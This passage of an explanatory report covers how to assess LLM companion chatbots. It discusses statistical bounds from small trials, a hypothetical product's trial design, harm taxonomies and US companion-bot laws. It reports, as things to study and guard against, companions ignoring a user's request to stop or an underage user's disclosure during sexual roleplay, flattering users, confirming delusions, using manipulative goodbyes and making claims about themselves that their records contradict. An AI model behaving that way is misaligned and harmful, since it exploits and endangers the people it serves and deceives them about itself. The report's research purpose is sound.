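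The grades apply to the claims, not to the studies that first suggested them. The grade for relational behaviour rests almost entirely on the newer trial, because FitTrack's statistics were too unreliable to support it. The table leaves out the idea that small talk builds trust because the experiments with REA never established it, so there is no finding to apply to LLM companions.

The findings on disclosure may conflict less than they seem to, because the SimSensei experiment compared talking to a program with being overheard by a person, not with talking to a person. But a company can't assume from the older result that telling users "no human is here" will make them open up or make them careful.

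Claims about trust need longer studies the most. In *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, Lindahl (2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team investigating whether months of harmless encouragement could make people more open to harmful suggestions. If so, testing a single conversation would not detect this risk.

Even when the older research supports a claim, it can suggest only the direction of an effect in LLM companions, not its size. For example, 69% of users told Laura they would miss her, but that figure is not a sound basis for forecasting how many people will grieve for a companion app. The older figures are useful for deciding what to measure.

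### What small trials cannot exclude

About 60 people talked to Laura during FitTrack. If every user had the same probability *p* of serious harm, the chance that none of the 60 would be seriously harmed is (1 − *p*)^60. For a risk of 1%, that chance is 55%, so a trial of this size would look safe more often than not.

The 95% upper bound is the risk at which a harmless trial would have been only 5% likely:

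*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The highest risk reasonably consistent with the trial's results is about 5%, which would be roughly half a million people among 10 million users. This isn't an estimate of how many people companions harm, and the true risk could be zero.

Dividing 3 by the number of people gives nearly the same answer. If none of 2,028 companion users suffered a serious harm, the bound would still be 0.15%, or 15,000 people among 10 million. To lower it to one user in 10,000, researchers would need to study about 30,000 users and find no serious harms.

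Small trials can rule out common harms. If a companion seriously harmed one user in ten, the chance of finding no cases among 60 people would be about 0.2%. But this applies only if the researchers would have noticed the harm, and the early trials did not systematically look for it. If their methods would have caught only half the cases, the upper bound on the rate of harm doubles to nearly 10%. A month-long trial would also miss a harm that takes six months to develop. And healthy adults who want to exercise more may be at less risk than people who seek out a companion because they are desperate.

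In a recent pilot, *Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026), two people, one of them the experimenter, talked to an LLM companion named Gumi for about a month. The experimenter checked for seven specific problems, including dependency, romantic pressure and talk of self-harm, and none arose. With only two participants, the upper bound on the rate of such problems is 78%, so the result provides almost no evidence about safety, and Verì does not claim that it does.

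### Risks that scripted agents could hardly produce

Laura had 974 dialogue states, and someone could have read them all before any participant met her. She could still give advice that didn't suit a particular user, but she couldn't say a sentence her designers hadn't written. A company can't read all of a language model's replies in advance, so some risks of LLM companions have no real counterpart in the older trials.

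One risk is that an LLM companion improvises a harmful reply. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, one user reported that a Character.AI bot kept using sexual language in a roleplay after the user said they were underage. Another reported that a bot, when told to stop, said it would carry on. The researchers could not verify these accounts. Laura could not have behaved this way unless somebody had written the lines.

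A companion could also strengthen a delusion. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found a tension between validation and delusion in Reddit discussions about using chatbots for support. Telling someone that their feelings make sense may comfort them after a quarrel, but the same kind of reply could confirm another person's belief that the neighbours are broadcasting their thoughts. ELIZA could turn such a belief into a question, while a language model can also invent evidence for the belief and raise it again the next day. Forum discussions can't show how often this happens or whether the chatbot caused the belief, and the experiments on flattery concerned ordinary disagreements rather than delusions.

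Long roleplay may also affect how young people remember events and see themselves. One user in the posts had trouble telling whether something had happened in real life or in a chat, and another felt their personality becoming more like the persona they played. A month of conversations about walking gave users little opportunity to experience either effect. Trying out an identity isn't necessarily harmful, though. One user said that trying different pronouns with a chatbot had helped them understand their gender.

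The older findings can't establish how serious these risks are, so researchers have to test what the new systems do. The Carnegie Mellon team is studying court documents from cases of alleged harm and developing conversations between chatbots and simulated users. Court cases can show how a conversation went wrong, but not how often this happens, because uneventful conversations don't lead to lawsuits. Simulated users let researchers test a companion's conduct in far more situations without putting anyone in danger. But because simulated users can't become lonely or attached, these tests can't show how the companion affects a person.

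### Assessing an imaginary product

Suppose a company plans to sell Hazel, an LLM companion for adults who live alone. Hazel remembers earlier conversations, sends a message every morning and tells users that it missed them. People in a small pilot talked to it for half an hour a day and said they loved it. Their praise doesn't show that Hazel reduces loneliness, because Laura's users in Boston also gave her near-perfect ratings and their loneliness barely changed.

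The company could start by testing Hazel with simulated users who say goodbye, describe a crisis, mention that they are 15, or gradually reveal a false belief over a week. If Hazel pleads with them to stay or agrees that the neighbours are broadcasting thoughts, the company should fix this before real people use Hazel.

It could then randomly assign people to the full Hazel, a version with its relational features switched off, or a puzzle app that takes about as much time. Comparing the two versions of Hazel would show what the relational features add. The puzzle group would show whether either version does better than an ordinary pastime.

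Plain Hazel should still be pleasant. It could say it was sorry to hear about a bad night, but it wouldn't claim feelings, start small talk, refer to a shared past or send the first message. The company would also have to check that switching off these features hadn't changed the advice. Raters who didn't know which version they were reading could compare answers to the same questions, including some in which the user was clearly in the wrong. Without this check, the full version might seem more comforting only because it flattered people more.

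The trial needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. If a fifth drop out, the company would need to recruit nearly 1,500 people in total. That is large by the standards of the older research but small for a product that might reach millions. Three months of use would give the novelty time to wear off.

The company should measure use and benefit separately and decide beforehand what would count as a benefit. It can measure use from the logs, including conversations in the middle of the night and attempts to leave. To measure benefit, it needs to track other things, such as well-being, sleep and whether people manage to do what they want to do. Suppose people use the full Hazel for 35 minutes a day and the plain one for 20, and both groups improve equally and by more than the puzzle group. The evidence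 would favour the plain version, because the relational features took up another 15 minutes a day without any detectable extra benefit, though the company's sales team would probably prefer the full one.

The trial should include a standard loneliness questionnaire, given at set times and not just after a comforting conversation. Participants should also record how much time they spend with other people. If loneliness falls while visits and phone calls hold steady, Hazel may be a useful supplement. If loneliness and human contact both fall, Hazel may be replacing human company, even if users are content with that.

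For the disclosure audit, the company would show participants a sample of what Hazel has stored about them and tell them who can read it, how long the company keeps it and what it uses it for. It would then ask whether they would still have shared that information. The proportion who say no would directly measure over-disclosure. Participants should be able to delete anything they regret sharing, and the research team should be able to count the answers without reading what participants disclosed.

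The audit should also check what Hazel tells users about itself. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, compare a companion's claims about itself with its users' judgements, its code and its records, and classify each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. They tried this on Lita, a companion that nine colleagues used for about a month. Lita was supposed to strengthen its picture of each user as evidence accumulated, but this never worked because the software compared observations by splitting text at the spaces, and Japanese doesn't normally have spaces between words. The users nevertheless gave Lita a middling score for understanding their interests.

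This matters for privacy as well as honesty. If Hazel promises to forget something, the user can see only that it stops mentioning the subject, but an auditor can check whether the company deleted the record. A companion with a memory also doesn't necessarily create a bond. Six of the nine colleagues described Lita as someone they didn't really know yet, and few thought they would miss it.

The trial should end with a planned withdrawal. Participants would know this before joining, so that nobody confided in Hazel for three months without realising they would lose access. The company could randomly assign Hazel's users either to a fixed end date or to a gradual reduction over several weeks, which would test whether weaning people off helps. Researchers would then contact everyone after a week, a month and three months, including people who say they don't miss Hazel, to ask about distress,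 loneliness, sleep and whether they had found a replacement.

This part of the trial needs the most care, since taking away a source of comfort can cause harm. Participants should have a person to call, and the researchers should agree in advance when they would stop the withdrawal. Because participants would know the withdrawal date from the beginning, some might hold back from becoming attached, so the results would probably underestimate the distress of users who lost Hazel without warning.

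Even a good result would not rule out rare harms from Hazel. If 800 people used either version and there were no serious incidents, the upper bound on the rate of such incidents would still be nearly 0.4%. The company would have to keep checking for harm after the launch and give users, relatives and doctors a way to report problems.

### What current risk taxonomies add

Hazel's assessors would also need to know what to look for in the conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance*, from November 2026, lists 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm. The researchers applied both lists to 114 conversations that 110 adults had with Character.AI or Replika, excluding those that consisted only of storytelling.

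At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but harm appeared in only 10.5%, so a company that counted every warning sign as harm would greatly overstate the danger. The most frequent behaviour was sharing details of one's private life, which many people would consider the purpose of a companion. The researchers accept that no single behaviour proves dependence and recommend responding to patterns that recur and build up.

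Separating reliance from harm is sensible, but the two lists overlap. "Emotional dependence" is listed as a behaviour, while "dependency" was the second most common harm. The two will often appear together simply because they describe much the same thing. The harms also vary in seriousness. One woman's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, which may have been good advice, but she felt worse because it reminded her that she couldn't afford one.

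Conversations alone can't show everything in Hazel's trial either. The signs closest to problematic use were rare. In five conversations, people said they had no need to talk to others, and in one, the researchers found compulsive returning. But someone who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to the companion. Many of the histories were also too short to show dependence developing. Among the 63 people whose records had usable times, half had histories that covered about two and a half hours or less.

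Automatic monitoring may help, though it would need human checks. Language models met the researchers' standard for detecting 12 of the 14 behaviours, but not the two rare signs just mentioned. The test was also easier than real monitoring, because a fifth of its examples contained the target behaviour, whereas users in the real conversations claimed an exclusive bond in only 16 of 12,726 messages. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages would raise about 127 false alarms.

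The September 2026 study of teenagers covers more of what happens outside the conversation. Namvarpour and colleagues sorted 17,053 quotations from Reddit into seven overlapping themes, including vulnerability in adolescence, sexual scripts, lost sleep and schoolwork, and the effects of updates and subscriptions. Hazel's assessment would not cover several of these because Hazel's users are adults and it doesn't offer roleplay. A companion for teenagers would need tests of whether it respects a refusal and whether users can keep the character from changing roles.

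The study also found benefits. One user said that practising romantic conversations with an AI gave them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. This is close to what attachment researchers call a secure base, although it is only one account.

The themes work better as a checklist of problems than as a measure of how common each one is. The researchers used a language model to estimate which posts came from teenagers and did not verify anyone's age. Their search favoured posts about distress and overuse, and the software that selected quotations prioritised dependence and difficulty stopping, so teenagers who chat briefly and without problems had little chance of appearing in the results.

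### What the law requires

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), has been in force since January 2026. The law defines companion chatbots by what they can do, so it may cover a general-purpose chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

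A second law, SB 1119, adds much more detailed rules for children. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Most of the new duties begin in July 2027.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to switch off long-term conversational memory and push notifications for children by default, with some memory exceptions for those aged 16 and over. It limits sessions to an hour and total use to two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering them excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional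 support.

Several of these rules address problems that the older researchers foresaw or that later experiments found. A chatbot must not ask a child to spend money to keep the relationship going, which is one form of the manipulation Bickmore and Picard feared. It also must not discourage breaks, but it is less clear whether this rule would stop a companion from saying "I want to say one more thing", the goodbye that kept people longest in the experiment, because the companion doesn't ask them to stay.

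There is less evidence for other rules. Switching off memory should remove some of the continuity that makes a relationship feel real, but FitTrack didn't test continuity on its own. The time limits are a reasonable precaution against heavy use, but none of the trials shows that the danger begins after one or two hours.

The law also requires less testing than Hazel's assessment. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess risks to children and describe how it evaluated them. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. The law does not require a controlled trial, and its definition of psychological harm covers only severe and reasonably foreseeable cases. Companies must test whether real children and parents can find and use the safety features, but they don't have to test whether the companion makes children lonelier.

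| Part of Hazel's assessment | California's design and data rules for children | The FTC's questions to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with relational features switched off | Restrict several features, but require no such trial | How companies develop and approve characters |
| Use and benefit | Limit time, but require no measure of benefit | How companies make money from engagement |
| Loneliness | Require no loneliness measure | How companies test for negative impacts |
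| Disclosure audit | Restrict advertising based on chats and the sale of personal information | How companies use and share what people tell chatbots |
| Planned withdrawal | Require no withdrawal study | No specific question about closing a service |

 

Most of the California rules would not apply to Hazel because it is for adults. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company that identifies and excludes children only has to meet the new law's age-check requirements and publish how it does so. SB 243's rules on suicidal thoughts and disclosure would still apply. These laws would not limit the length of a lonely 70-year-old's sessions or protect them against flattery. One reason to treat adults differently is that they can decide for themselves how to spend an evening, but the experiments on manipulative goodbyes and flattering chatbots found effects in adults.

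Other states are also focusing on children. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by September. The laws in nine of those states are due to take effect in 2027. An Oregon law requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from simulating emotional dependence on a child. In October, New York added a ban on a dozen "unsafe" companion features for under-18s, effective January 2027. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that penalties could include shutting down a chatbot and destroying data.

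In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) objects that many bills copy ineffective measures from social media, such as age verification and blanket bans, and could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Some posts in the teenage study support part of this argument. One user had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor, and another left a platform when it asked to scan their face. But several posts also favoured sensible limits and a ban on sexual material, so they are not an argument against all regulation.

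The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken a broader approach. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's maker, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companions for harm, make money from engagement and use people's conversations (FTC, 2025). The inquiry is a study and does not set safety rules, but it could obtain the companies' own evidence about what happens to people who use their products for months, which most academic researchers lack.
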